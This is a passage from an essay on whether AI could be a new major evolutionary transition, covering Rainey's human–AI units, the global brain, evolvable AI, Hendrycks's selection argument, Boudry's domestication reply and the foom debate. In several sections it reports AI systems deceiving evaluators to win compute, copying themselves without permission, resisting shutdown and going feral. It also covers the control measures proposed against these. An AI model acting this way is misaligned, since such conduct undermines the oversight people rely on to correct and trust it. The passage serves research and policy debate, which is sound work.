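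He imagines bacteria in a pond with little oxygen. Cells that attach to a reed at the surface get more oxygen and grow into a mat around it. The reeds are too far apart for the mats to touch. When a mat becomes too heavy, it collapses, and a cell from another mat may settle on the empty reed and start a new mat like the one it came from. The mats now reproduce, although the cells have not evolved any ability to make them do so. Producing glue slows the cells' growth but makes their mats last longer, so the mats have more chances to colonise other reeds.

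Rainey's colleagues tested the principle with two strains of a bacterium that were identical except that one glowed red and the other green. They put equal numbers of each into 60 small wells, where the mixture looked yellow. After 48 hours they chose 30 of the 60 communities and discarded the rest. They moved two samples of about 100 cells from each chosen community into separate fresh wells, which brought the number back to 60. They did this 35 times.

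In one version the researchers always chose the yellowest communities, and in the other they chose at random. The green strain grows faster than the red. If its advantage were 10 percent in each cycle, an equal mixture would be about 97 percent green after 35 cycles. Green took over every community when the researchers chose at random, but mixed communities persisted when they chose for yellowness. Random sampling helped, because a sample of 100 cells from an equal mixture will often contain anywhere from 40 to 60 green ones, so the wells always differed and the researchers could choose the yellower ones.

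In this experiment, the communities depended entirely on the wells and the researchers to reproduce. For a true transition, they would have to hold together by themselves. Rainey explains how that might happen. At first, only one in ten new communities might resemble its parent. If a red mutant then appeared that tended to interact with green cells, so that half of its community's offspring resembled the parent, those communities would soon replace the others. In mathematical models, such interactions evolve and keep the mixture stable even after the outside selection stops, but the bacterial experiment did not reach that stage.

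### How a child might inherit an AI

Rainey thinks human societies are very unlikely to become reproducing units like beehives. People would have strong reasons to break the rules that held such groups together, and only a harsh outside authority could enforce them. But he thinks a person and a personal AI could become a unit quite easily.

People already meet the conditions for natural selection. Personal AIs vary, because each learns from its own user, but they do not reproduce. Rainey proposes that society could supply this missing step by requiring everyone to have an AI and by copying what a parent's AI has learned onto a child's device when the child receives it. The child and the new AI would then resemble the parent and the parent's AI.

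Some pairs must also leave more descendants than others. Rainey points out that phones already affect people's health, travel and choice of partner. If one family's AI became good at noticing early signs of illness, the children who inherited copies of it might be more likely to survive and have children. That AI would then become more common over the generations, and so would any genes that made people more inclined to follow its advice. Rainey expects people and AIs to adapt to each other until people depend on their AIs so heavily that the rule is no longer necessary.

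Children could inherit AI from their parents without anyone putting it into human genes, much as parents already hand down a phone with their apps and accounts on it. Rainey suggests that copying one parent's AI would work better than mixing the AIs of both, as it does with mitochondria. He also warns that a government or religious group could interfere with the copying and spread AIs that served its own aims.

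A similar argument could be made about hammers, which also affect survival and which parents can also hand down. Rainey accepts much of the comparison, but an AI can learn from its user and respond at once, which a hammer can hardly do, and he thinks this could make people and AI depend on each other much faster.

### Parts that a lineage makes for itself

In 2025, Rainey and the biologist Michael Hochberg proposed a different arrangement. *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (Bownds, 2025) reprints their description of an AI spread throughout the world's institutions. This AI does not reproduce, but competition favours systems that last and coordinate people well. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025) describes people as supplying reproduction and energy, while the AI serves as the information hub. Rainey and Hochberg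 see early signs of this arrangement in AI's influence on education, careers and the choice of partners, and in people's growing reliance on AI for memory and decisions.

The comparison with the complex cell is imperfect because the microbes that merged were separate organisms, whereas people made AI. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, therefore describes another way for a new individual to form, called an autogenic transition. A lineage makes the new part itself, and its descendants inherit that part as a component of a larger whole.

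Living things often make new parts without becoming a new kind of individual. When a cell duplicates a gene, the copy may take on a new function but remains part of the same organism. In an earlier draft, Rainey gives a closer precedent, the peroxisome, a compartment that complex cells build from their own proteins and pass on when they divide. But a peroxisome has no DNA and no evolutionary interests of its own. Language also arose within our species, and every child acquires it, but it has no interests apart from those of its speakers.

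Some cancers have gone much further: tumour cells that arose in one animal have become lineages that spread from host to host, in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish. These lineages evolve separately from their hosts and harm them. Rainey sees them as proof that an organism can produce a new evolving lineage from its own body. He thinks such a lineage could instead become part of its host's reproduction. Some support comes from laboratory work on bacteria, in which mutant cells that exploited simple groups could also help those groups reproduce.

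The autogenic idea changes what one would look for as evidence of a transition. Where the part came from matters less than whether the offspring of the whole inherit it. Rainey also thinks this kind of transition would be easy to miss, because people may go on thinking of AI as a tool while it becomes part of how they reproduce and bring up children. He describes three ways in which people and AI could become linked:

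| Form of AI | Does the AI reproduce? | What selection could act on |
|---|---|---|
| A lasting system that its developers retrain | No | People, in conditions that the AI shapes |
| AIs that form lineages of their own | Yes, independently | Partnerships, if the partners' reproduction becomes linked |
| AI copied from parents to children | Yes, along with people | The pair |

Rainey places today's language models in the top row and calls their situation "persistence without descent". Retraining preserves improvements, but it produces the next version of one system instead of many competing offspring. Such a system could favour some kinds of people over others without forming a new individual with them.

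Companies might offer another route. They compete, but they do not normally have offspring. Rainey suggests that this could change if an AI held a company's knowledge and its methods for training and decision-making. Someone could copy that AI to a new place, where it would recruit staff and build a company much like the original. Markets would then favour the combinations of staff and AI that copied themselves most reliably. Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) makes clear that Rainey is describing conditions for such transitions, not predicting that they will happen.

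### Society as the new controller

Turchin expected people to unite under a higher level of control, and the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen, who worked with him, has developed this idea into a theory of the global brain. Heylighen defines the global brain as the intelligence that emerges from all the people and machines interacting through the Internet. He thinks it acts as a nervous system for society, which he regards as a single organism made of people. His *Conceptions of a Global Brain* traces the idea to earlier writers such as the philosopher Herbert Spencer, who compared society to a living body, and the novelist H. G. Wells.

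In *Return to Eden*, Heylighen (2013) argues that superhuman intelligence will be spread across all people and devices rather than contained in one AI system. An AGI would then be an important new part of this global brain, and the metasystem transition would be the growth of the whole network.

Traffic navigation is a small example of how such a network can control something. When drivers' phones report that a road is slow, the service sends other drivers another way. This feedback controls traffic even though no driver directs it. But a company chose the service's goal, whereas P2P Foundation's *Global Brain* describes a network that no person, organisation or computer controls.

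It is hard to see how something that nobody controls could be a controller. Heylighen could answer that no single cell controls a brain either. But a brain's cells belong to one body and survive or die with it, while companies and governments often have conflicting goals. Heylighen and Campbell recognised this problem in 1995, arguing that similar systems tend to compete in ways that leave the whole group worse off, so a society needs shared controls to hold it together. Principia Cybernetica's *Human society* (1995) calls a person a "profoundly ambivalent social animal" because people, unlike sterile worker ants, compete to reproduce even as they cooperate. Heylighen and Campbell therefore expected global integration to be slow and difficult.

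Cadell Last, who worked at the Global Brain Institute in Brussels, looked for past examples of society gaining a new controller. Last (2015), in *Human Metasystem Transition (HMST) Theory*, finds three, and suggests that a fourth may be starting. Each combines a new source of energy with a new medium for information:

| New level of control | Energy | Information | Typical or largest size |
|---|---|---|---|
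| Bands and tribes | Hunting | Language | 100 to 250 people |
| Chiefdoms and kingdoms | Farming | Writing | Up to 100 million |
| Nation-states | Fossil fuels | Printing | Up to 1.5 billion |
| Unknown | Renewable energy, perhaps fusion | The Internet | Perhaps the whole world |

In the industrial case, printing spread the knowledge needed to exploit coal and oil, and the energy from those fuels gave more people the chance to read. Last also notes that each new level controlled a larger area and took less time to establish. The change to hunting took hundreds of thousands of years or more, while industrialisation has taken a few centuries.

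Last says the new medium has always come before the new energy source became stable. This pattern suits his forecast, because the Internet is more developed than renewable energy, but farming does not fit it well. By his own dates, farming began about 11,000 years ago, some 6,000 years before writing, so he has to argue that farming societies became stable only much later. The Inca Empire, one of his examples of a large agricultural state, also had no writing in the usual sense and kept its records on knotted cords.

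He also admits that he does not know what the next controller would be. It might be a world body like the United Nations, a union of states, stronger local government, or something new that uses AI. His theory is about new controllers, so the forecast is missing its most important part.

### Dependence, updates and switching

Dependence on AI would not by itself make people and AI one evolutionary individual. Farmers and wheat depend on each other, but a farmer's children can grow a different crop or leave the land. Rainey agrees, arguing in his draft that a lasting AI can prepare the conditions for a transition but that only shared reproduction completes one. The worldwide AI that he and Hochberg describe could come closest to shared reproduction in a society whose institutions allowed people to have children only in connection with a particular AI system.

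Software updates are a bigger problem for the idea of inherited AI. A human generation lasts about 25 years, while AI companies release new models every few months. Suppose each year updates erase a fifth of whatever makes one family's AI distinctive. After 25 years, less than half a percent of it would remain for the grandchildren to inherit.

Speed alone does not rule the idea out. In the bacterial experiment, cells also multiplied much faster than communities did, and selection on the communities still worked. But nothing entered the wells from outside. A company that updates every customer's AI in effect pours the same culture into every well, which removes the differences that selection needs. Rainey's scheme therefore requires each AI to keep much of what it learned from its own family through these updates.

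People also switch from one AI to another. Rainey discusses a similar case, the microbes in the human body. He says people and their microbes would evolve as units if babies received all their microbes from their mothers and acquired none later. By the same reasoning, every change of AI provider weakens the connection between a person and an inherited AI. Rainey relies on law or custom to preserve that connection, and his draft also mentions AI embedded in the brain or tied to a person's identity. However, his argument against human groups as units seems to apply here too, because someone who inherited a poor AI would have a strong reason to break the law or custom and get a better one.

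Even under a strict rule, the process would be slow. The 35 cycles of the bacterial experiment took 70 days, while 35 human generations would take almost 900 years. The companies Rainey describes could reproduce much faster, because a business can open a new branch in weeks. Franchises already come close to this, since each new restaurant in a chain copies the menu, training and rules of the others. But companies also imitate their rivals and buy the same AI models, so their offspring might not stay distinct for long.

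These objections apply to claims about shared reproduction. They do not count against the global brain hypothesis, which requires only a new form of control, or against Agüera y Arcas's view if he means only that AI is a new way of storing and passing on information.

### What became of the parts in earlier mergers

Past transitions give people some reason to worry about their freedom, because the parts that joined lost much of their independence, though not always equally. In the complex cell, the host gave rise to the nucleus, while the bacterium that became the mitochondrion lost most of its genes and came under the nucleus's control. Rainey concludes that people could end up like mitochondria, essential but controlled by something else. He adds that having created AI would not protect them, because selection on the combined unit would favour whichever part coordinated it best.

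Hochberg is less worried, saying in the Max Planck Institute's announcement that such a change would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", since earlier losses of autonomy led to more complex and stable forms of life. That describes what happened to the larger units. The success of complex cells cannot show that people would be content as parts, because people have wishes that can be frustrated and mitochondria do not. Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) reports that Rainey and Hochberg want people to steer the process so that they cooperate with AI and keep their agency.

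Such a union need not have a single mind. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, argues that people and AI could form an evolutionary individual but would need further organisation to think as one. Turchin expected people's minds to merge, but in the kind of unit Rainey describes, people might keep separate minds and still have less say over their lives.

Agüera y Arcas thinks people have already lost some independence. City dwellers specialise so narrowly that few could feed themselves, and in one study most people, even bicycle owners, could not correctly draw where a bicycle's pedals and chain go. This kind of loss is easier to reverse than a mitochondrion's, because a person can learn how a bicycle works in an afternoon. Rainey expects the companies he describes to select, train and keep staff who comply with the AI's routines and decisions, which would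 put more pressure on people. Workers could still leave as long as other employers did not run on the same system.

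## The view that AI could become an evolving lineage of its own

AI might also evolve independently of human reproduction. In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned of this in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Müller studies how viruses evolve, and Szathmáry co-wrote the original list of major transitions. The three researchers think AI may soon evolve in Darwin's sense, and that this could become a new major transition well before anyone builds an AGI.

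### What makes AI evolvable

The paper abstract reprinted in the Living Library's *Evolvable AI* defines evolvable AI as AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. AI can meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection (variation, heredity and differences in reproductive success) even if it has no goal of spreading. Suppose a company publishes a language model that anyone can download. Thousands of people adjust their copies, some for medical questions and some for writing jokes, so the copies vary. Anyone who starts from an adjusted copy gets most of its features, which provides heredity. Popular versions become the starting point for many others, while unpopular ones leave no successors.

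Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish two ways AI could evolve. In the breeder scenario, humans choose which AIs to copy, as farmers choose which cattle to breed. In the ecosystem scenario, competition in an open environment determines which AIs survive and spread. A breeder can discard a version that lies to its users, but in an ecosystem that version will multiply if lying helps it get copied.

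Breeding is already routine in AI research. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes several of the paper's examples. Promptbreeder evolves prompts, the written instructions for how a language model should approach a task. AutoML-Zero started with basic mathematical operations and evolved short programs that rediscovered some core ideas of machine learning.

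The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of agents, which are AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves. It picks one, has a language model write a new version of its code, tests that version, and stores it if it works well. Because the agents' task is coding, an agent that gets better at it also gets better at improving agents. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think such methods are moving AI closer to the ecosystem scenario, though most still run in closed test environments under human oversight.

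### Evolution inside a computer

Digital ecosystems have existed for more than 30 years. In Tom Ray's Tierra, self-copying programs competed for memory and processing time. Ray gave them no goal. Some programs evolved into parasites, which skipped the demanding steps of copying and took what they needed from their neighbours. The hosts evolved resistance, and then other programs exploited the parasites. Cooperative programs also appeared, and cheats invaded them.

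Another system, Avida, keeps each program in its own protected memory and rewards it for performing logical tasks. When researchers let hosts and parasites evolve against each other in Avida, the conflict repeatedly produced more complex functions.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry conclude that selfish behaviour normally results when things multiply, vary and inherit traits in an ecosystem. The Tierra experiments are good evidence that cheating needs neither intelligence nor intention. They are weaker evidence about commercial AI, because Tierra had no customers to reject badly behaved programs and no company to withdraw them.

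### Why AI could evolve faster than organisms

An AI can pass on what it has learned, whereas a weightlifter's children do not inherit their parent's muscles. Biologists call the inheritance of acquired traits Lamarckian, after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how much time this kind of inheritance can save.

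In the model, each individual chooses one of two actions. Action A succeeds in a proportion p of generations and action B in the rest, and individuals that choose wrongly leave no offspring. If everyone in a lineage chooses A, the lineage dies out the first time B is the right choice. It grows fastest in the long run if the proportion choosing A, called f, equals p. Otherwise, it loses growth in each generation equal to

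p × ln(p/f) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

If A succeeds 80 percent of the time but only half the lineage chooses it, the loss is 0.19, so in a typical generation the lineage falls about 18 percent further behind an ideal one. Under natural selection alone, an ideal lineage that starts as one individual in a million would need about 72 generations to make up half the population, or about 108 if it starts as one in a billion.

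If children inherit what their parents have learned, and each generation closes half of the remaining gap, the proportion choosing A rises from 50 to 79 percent in five generations, even when no individual had the ideal behaviour at the start. Lo and Zhao find that adaptation is faster still if individuals produce several altered versions of themselves, test them and keep the best. Testing more versions always helps, though on hard problems the benefit levels off. These advantages require that learning works well enough and that the test measures the right thing. If the test is wrong, testing more versions leads to the wrong behaviour sooner, while the measured results keep improving.

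AI can also borrow abilities from other lineages, so a useful change can spread without evolving again in each one. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this to bacteria acquiring genes for antibiotic resistance from quite different bacteria, without waiting for the right mutation. A language model might work out what it needs to survive or copy itself, then find code that provides it. Developers already combine parts of different models, and they can add small modules, called adapters, to change what a model does.

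### Why the danger might come before AGI

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry regard AGI as an arbitrary threshold. They think the point at which AI is complex enough to keep evolving greater complexity may be more important. AI could become dangerous before then, since simple organisms can manipulate much cleverer ones. The rabies virus, for instance, changes mammals' behaviour in ways that help it spread. People also have exploitable weaknesses, such as a taste for sugar or a wish for affection, and Müller and colleagues think language models can already exploit the latter.

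An evolving lineage can also do great harm without manipulating anyone. The oxygen from photosynthesis, for example, made much of the planet hostile to earlier forms of life. *Robot Evolution* similarly argued in 2021 that evolving robots with only animal intelligence could be dangerous because of their bodies, their numbers and their ability to cooperate, as ants and wasps do.

To prevent this, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want to control how AI reproduces. Their proposals include:

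- requiring human approval before an AI deploys itself or runs itself on new computers
- recording where adapters and merged models come from, and reviewing them as if they were genetic material
- testing regularly for deception, so that deceptive systems do worse
- licensing developers, releasing systems in stages, auditing them and keeping a way to override them

According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, they want central human control of AI reproduction to be absolute. They argue that partial control can make the problem worse, as antibiotics do when they leave resistant bacteria alive. If a security check catches 99 of every 100 self-copying programs, the survivor is likely to be one that the check is bad at detecting, and its copies will inherit that advantage. But absolute control would be hard to reconcile with publishing models for anyone to download,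 because the publisher cannot recall the copies.

### Hendrycks's argument that selection favours selfish AI

The novelist Samuel Butler suggested in 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species*, that machines might evolve to rule over people. The best-known modern version of this idea is in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, argues there that AI development already meets Lewontin's conditions, because many developers make different systems and competition determines which features become common.

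He expects competition between companies, and between armed forces, to favour AIs that replace human workers, deceive people and gain power. For example, two companies might use AI to run their warehouses. One has a manager approve every decision, while the other lets the AI act alone and so delivers faster. If customers prefer fast delivery, the cautious company must copy its rival or lose business, so human control shrinks even though neither company wanted that.

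Hendrycks calls a trait "selfish" if it increases AIs' influence at people's expense, whatever the AI intends, so the term covers much more than a drive to survive or dominate. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which he wrote with Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, gives the example of an AI that helps people build more intelligent AIs that happen to be harder to understand. This counts as selfish because people lose some control over how AIs work inside. To counter these pressures, Hendrycks suggests designing AIs' motivations carefully, limiting what they can do, and building institutions that encourage cooperation.

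### Who controls reproduction

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?* that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. They agree that AI meets Lewontin's conditions. But dogs meet them too, and people have bred many dogs to be meek and obedient by keeping aggressive animals from reproducing. Evolution tends to produce selfish animals when selection is blind, meaning that nobody chooses which ones reproduce. Hendrycks shows that AI undergoes selection in the wide sense, which only requires meeting Lewontin's conditions, but his conclusion requires blind selection.

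In their view, a population is domesticated if humans decide which members breed, and it goes feral if it escapes that control. By this test AI has so far been domesticated, because people decide which systems to develop, release or abandon. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild and copying itself. Developers also have reasons to remove systems that deceive or disobey, which puts such traits at a disadvantage.

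Domestication is a matter of degree, since most house cats still choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich therefore use Godfrey-Smith's idea of Darwinian spaces. It places each case along several dimensions, such as how accurately things are copied and how much their success depends on their own features, rather than simply classifying it as evolving by natural selection or not. Most computer viruses are a marginal case because they reproduce without mutating.

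AI development differs from a typical Darwinian process in at least three ways:

| Dimension | Typical Darwinian evolution | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| How new variants arise | Mostly small changes that nobody plans | Often large changes that engineers design |
| Where features come from | One or two parents | Many sources, including rival companies |
| What decides success | Blind selection | Choices by developers, customers and regulators |

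Borrowing from rivals weakens selection because it keeps lineages from staying distinct. But Boudry and Friederich consider the last row most important, because an intelligent selector can steer the result even when variation is random.

Boudry and Friederich also doubt that competition must make technology more dangerous. Flying became much safer while airlines competed, because passengers wanted safety and governments regulated it. After the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, the cost of legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over time. They admit that AI is harder to regulate, since it has more uses and engineers understand less of how it works. But breeders worked for thousands of years without knowing about DNA, and their selection was not blind, even though some crops unexpectedly turned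 poisonous.

Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that domesticated AI could be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI to kill. They also agree that AIs that reproduced and competed without supervision could become selfish and resist attempts to switch them off. They add that a highly intelligent AI might plan its own evolution, which, like domestication, would not be blind selection.

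### How breeding could go wrong

The comparison with airlines works best when customers can see failures. Passengers hear about crashes, but people may not notice that an AI has misled them. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) examines what happens when such deception goes unnoticed. In this model, AIs design their own successors, but humans control reproduction by deciding how much computing power each one gets.

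Harris proves that AIs will come to win as much computing power as any reachable design could, under two conditions. The amount an AI can win must have an upper limit, and every AI must have at least some fixed chance of starting a line of near-identical descendants. But the AIs that win computing power may not be the most useful. Suppose an AI's score from evaluators is its real ability plus the points it gains by deceiving them. An AI with an ability of 6 that gains 3 points by deception scores 9 and beats an honest AI with an ability of 8. In the long run, selection favours both ability and deception. Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgement.

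Objective tests can also produce unwanted traits, as Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. They gave arithmetic problems to 20 agents that used the same language model and differed only in their prompts. Each agent began with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for every answer. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one, whose prompt they adapted from a successful agent's.

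One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer. Another did not penalise mistakes but charged one unit for every token, or piece of text, that an agent wrote. An agent using 309 tokens per problem, the average at the start, lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth. In a third group, the researchers replaced agents at random. They ran each version ten times for 25 rounds:

| Rule | Correct answers, first round to last | Tokens per problem, first round to last |
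|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Charging for tokens made accuracy collapse because the model does arithmetic better when it writes out its working. Prompts that discouraged this saved money, so they spread. One such prompt read, "You are a silent calculator". Nobody told the agents about the payments or whether their answers were right, so they could not have been scheming. The changes in the random group could have been due to chance, but accuracy ended far lower in the market that charged for tokens, which suggests selection.

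The experiment shows that a market can breed AI for a harmful trait that nobody chose. The agents only became careless, so the experiment does not show that markets breed AIs that seek power. A real customer would also stop paying for wrong sums. Pilgrim and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that in some fields people cannot check an AI's work, or do not bother to.

### The exchange of July 2026

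Boudry answered the warning about evolvable AI in a detailed essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, and condensed it into a letter that the journal published in July. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had argued that domestication is a poor comparison, because breeding a cow for milk does not help it escape, whereas breeding AI for intelligence may weaken human control. Boudry replies that chess computers have far surpassed people at chess without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only play chess, so its record is weak evidence about an agent that can write code and use the internet.

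They had also pointed out that when anyone can copy and change a model, no single breeder is in charge. Users may select for engaging or addictive AI, and criminals may select for skill at attacking computers. Boudry answers that this is still breeding, with many breeders instead of one. Thousands of farmers and dog owners shaped crops and dogs this way, and their different tastes produced many breeds. He also does not think the Darwin Gödel Machine is close to evolving outside human control, because the people who built it chose the coding tests that decide which agents succeed.

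In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) focus on what breeders can observe. As AI grows more complex, people will have to judge it by its outward behaviour, and they can miss rare disasters that way. If a system fails catastrophically once in a million uses, 100,000 tests have less than a 10 percent chance of revealing the problem. Yet at 10 million uses a day, the system will fail about ten times a day.

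In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry concedes that this is probably true and carries some risk, but says all breeders worked this way until recently. That answers the claim that such selection is blind, but not the worry about rare failures. A farmer can destroy a crop of new potatoes that turns out to be poisonous, while a faulty AI may already be running in millions of places.

They also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues say that AI can acquire it through training as well as evolution, and could use it to gain power over people and eventually to reproduce. Boudry thinks language models only appear to deceive, because they continue stories as people would. A deceptive animal gains some benefit, such as more offspring, but he sees no such benefit for a language model once it is in use. He also argues that companies retrain models that behave deceptively, so selection works against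 the trait. However, retraining selects against only the deception that companies detect, and in Harris's model undetected deception helps an AI's lineage.

Müller and colleagues argue that the danger is near, citing findings that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions or permission. They admit that this ability did not come from evolution, but say it could make the ecosystem scenario possible.

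On policy, they invoke the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off measures against serious or irreversible harm. Since the possible harms include the collapse of society, they want regulation to guard against the worst outcomes that experts consider possible. Boudry objects that excessive caution also causes harm. He blames opposition to nuclear power for tens of thousands of deaths from air pollution, and opposition to genetically modified rice for blindness from vitamin A deficiency. But he accepts that a stricter rule might make sense for irreversible catastrophes.

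They also disagree about a comparison with COVID-19. In the April paper, Müller and colleagues had asked whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry called this overblown because the virus's lineage had evolved in wild animals for a very long time, while AI has always been domesticated. Müller and colleagues say they meant that people knew how such diseases could arise and could have regulated the risks more strictly. Boudry doubts that anyone could have foreseen every way such a disease could arise, or that regulation could have removed the risk.

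### Measuring how evolvable a system is

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, also responded in July. They find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but think regulators cannot enforce it without something to measure. They propose checking each system for five properties:

- It can copy itself or start new instances without a person.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions.
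- Those features can change, for example when the system rewrites itself.
- Something favours some versions over others, such as profit, popularity or skill at avoiding detection.
- It has access to an environment such as the internet, cloud computers or robots.

The first four are close to Lewontin's conditions, and the last is whether a system can reach the outside world. Rana and Singh also want developers of powerful agents to keep records of each system's ancestry. They would make release depend on firm limits, including bans on AI acquiring cloud computing or deploying itself without supervision, and on tests that it shuts down when told to. Their proposal is more a checklist than a scale, because they do not say how much of each property is too much.

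### How much of the dispute remains

Boudry, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry all think that blind evolution of AI would be dangerous, and Boudry endorses a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild. They disagree mainly about how near the danger is, which depends on who controls AI copying in practice. *We're not on track to explore the whole design space* (2026) takes a position close to Boudry's. It predicts that ruthless AIs would win an open competition among highly intelligent agents of every possible design, but argues that AI in 2026 is not developing that way, because computing costs and past choices limit developers to a small range of designs.

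They also differ about how bad an escape would be. Boudry thinks feral AI will probably appear eventually, either by accident or through deliberate release. He expects a long arms race like the one against computer viruses, with well-behaved AIs hunting feral ones. He also notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. This gives some reassurance about extinction, but a parasite can do enormous damage without killing every host.

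### Whether a new lineage would be a major transition

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see AI's growing complexity, its new forms of heredity, and teams of agents that work as larger units as early signs of a major transition. They are more cautious about whether a transition has happened, because people still maintain AI systems and limit how freely those systems can evolve.

The new form of heredity fits Szathmáry's broad definition best. People have copied software exactly for decades, but most of it contained only what programmers had written. A trained model contains skills it has learned, and copying the model copies all of them at once. A person who masters a language or a trade cannot pass on that skill so completely.

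An AI lineage would not need to merge with anything, but that does not necessarily rule it out as a transition, since Szathmáry's list includes language, which also involved no merger.

Teams of agents might eventually meet the narrower definition, which requires a new kind of individual. Today, an agent can leave one team and work in another, and developers can copy it without copying the team. If a team's members could work and be copied only together, the team would be more like an animal body. The merger would then be between AIs and would not include people.

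In the announcement from his institute, Szathmáry warned of a major transition in which evolvable AI would "replace or at least dominate humans", but replacement is not one of his criteria for such a transition. Mammals became the dominant large land animals after the dinosaurs died out, without any change in how they stored information or in what counted as an individual. An AI lineage could likewise displace people without being a major transition.

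## The view that self-improving AI would be a leap in the speed of improvement

An AI that displaced people without changing heredity or individuality might still be a leap of another kind if it made improvement much faster. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued about this in 2008 on a blog they shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" is their word for an AI improving itself at explosive speed.

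Hanson and Yudkowsky both expected intelligent machines to transform the world, but they disagreed about whether a single AI could do it alone. Hanson put the chance that one hand-written AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1 percent, and thought Yudkowsky put it at more than 10 percent.

### Two earlier leaps in the search for better designs

Yudkowsky sees the history of life as a search for good designs, which are very rare among all possible designs. Randomly rearranging the parts of a car, for example, would almost never produce anything that could travel. In *Optimization and the Singularity* (2008), he calls anything that regularly finds such rare designs an "optimisation process", which includes both natural selection and human thought.

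Before the first self-copying molecule, nothing in the universe searched in this way. A star that burned longer than others did not pass on its features to new stars. Once a molecule could copy itself, natural selection could build on each success. Yudkowsky thinks this mattered far more than the number of copies. If such a molecule had one chance in 10³⁰ of forming and then made 10 billion copies, the chance of finding one would still be only one in 10²⁰.

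The second leap was the human brain. Natural selection takes millions of years to produce complex new machinery, whereas a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. Other animals had been learning for hundreds of millions of years, but whatever a cat learned was lost when it died. People could use language and writing to build on one another's work.

### Improving the improver

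Yudkowsky distinguishes the object level, which is whatever a process improves, from the meta level, which is the process itself. In evolution, a cat is at the object level, while mutation and selection are at the meta level. Sharper eyes help a cat hunt but do not change how natural selection works. Sexual reproduction did change it, by mixing two parents' genes before selection acted on the result. Yudkowsky argues that such changes are rare because a feature that would speed up evolution a thousand generations later is selected only if it also helps its owners soon.

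People have barely changed their own meta level either. They have learned from science to think more carefully, but a physicist's brain has the same basic parts as the first farmer's. An AI that understood its own design could rewrite the part that does the improving, and the better version could then do the same. Yudkowsky credits the idea of this "intelligence explosion" to the mathematician I. J. Good. In Turchin's similar stairway effect, each tool helps to make the next, but the toolmaker's brain stays the same.

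Suppose a program scores 100 for skill at designing programs. If engineers improve it at a constant rate, they might add 10 points a month. If each improvement also makes others easier to find, they might instead add 10 percent of the current score each month. Yudkowsky notes that this kind of growth needs no change at the meta level, because knowledge can build on itself while brains stay the same. But if the program does the engineering, a higher score also makes it a better engineer, so the percentage rises too, perhaps from 10 percent at a score of 100 to 20 percent at 200.

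| Time | Constant gain | Constant percentage | Percentage rises with the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 month | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 6 months | 160 | 177 | 212 |
| 12 months | 220 | 314 | 1,966 |
| 15 months | 250 | 418 | 1.6 million |

After six months the scores are still close enough that an observer could easily miss the difference. But the final column is based on the assumption that improvements never get harder to find.

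### When self-improvement stalls

Yudkowsky gives an example in which they do. An optimising compiler is a program that makes other programs run faster. Suppose someone runs one on its own code and it becomes 20 percent faster. It can use the time saved to look for more shortcuts, so the next version is 24 percent faster than the original and the one after that 24.8 percent. Each gain is a fifth of the previous one, so the total never passes 25 percent.

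Yudkowsky compares self-improving AI with a nuclear reactor, where physicists use k for the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago raised k to 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. If k had been 0.9994, each initial fission would have led to about 1,700 in all before the chain died out. For AI, Yudkowsky asks how many further improvements each improvement would trigger. He expects progress either to stay almost flat or to explode, because only a narrow range of values for this number would produce anything in between.

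Yudkowsky acknowledges a weakness in the comparison. Each fission is much like the last, but every improvement to a program has to be new. An AI could therefore start with k above 1 and drop below it after using up the easy improvements, which would produce a burst of progress followed by a slowdown.

One early program shows that an AI can rewrite its own methods and still stop improving. In the 1980s, Douglas Lenat built EURISKO, which followed rules of thumb and could revise them, including its rules for making revisions. It became champion at a war game called Traveller without having played a human before. But it then stopped finding improvements, even with Lenat's help. Yudkowsky thinks it lacked insight, by which he means abstract understanding that solves a whole range of problems at once.

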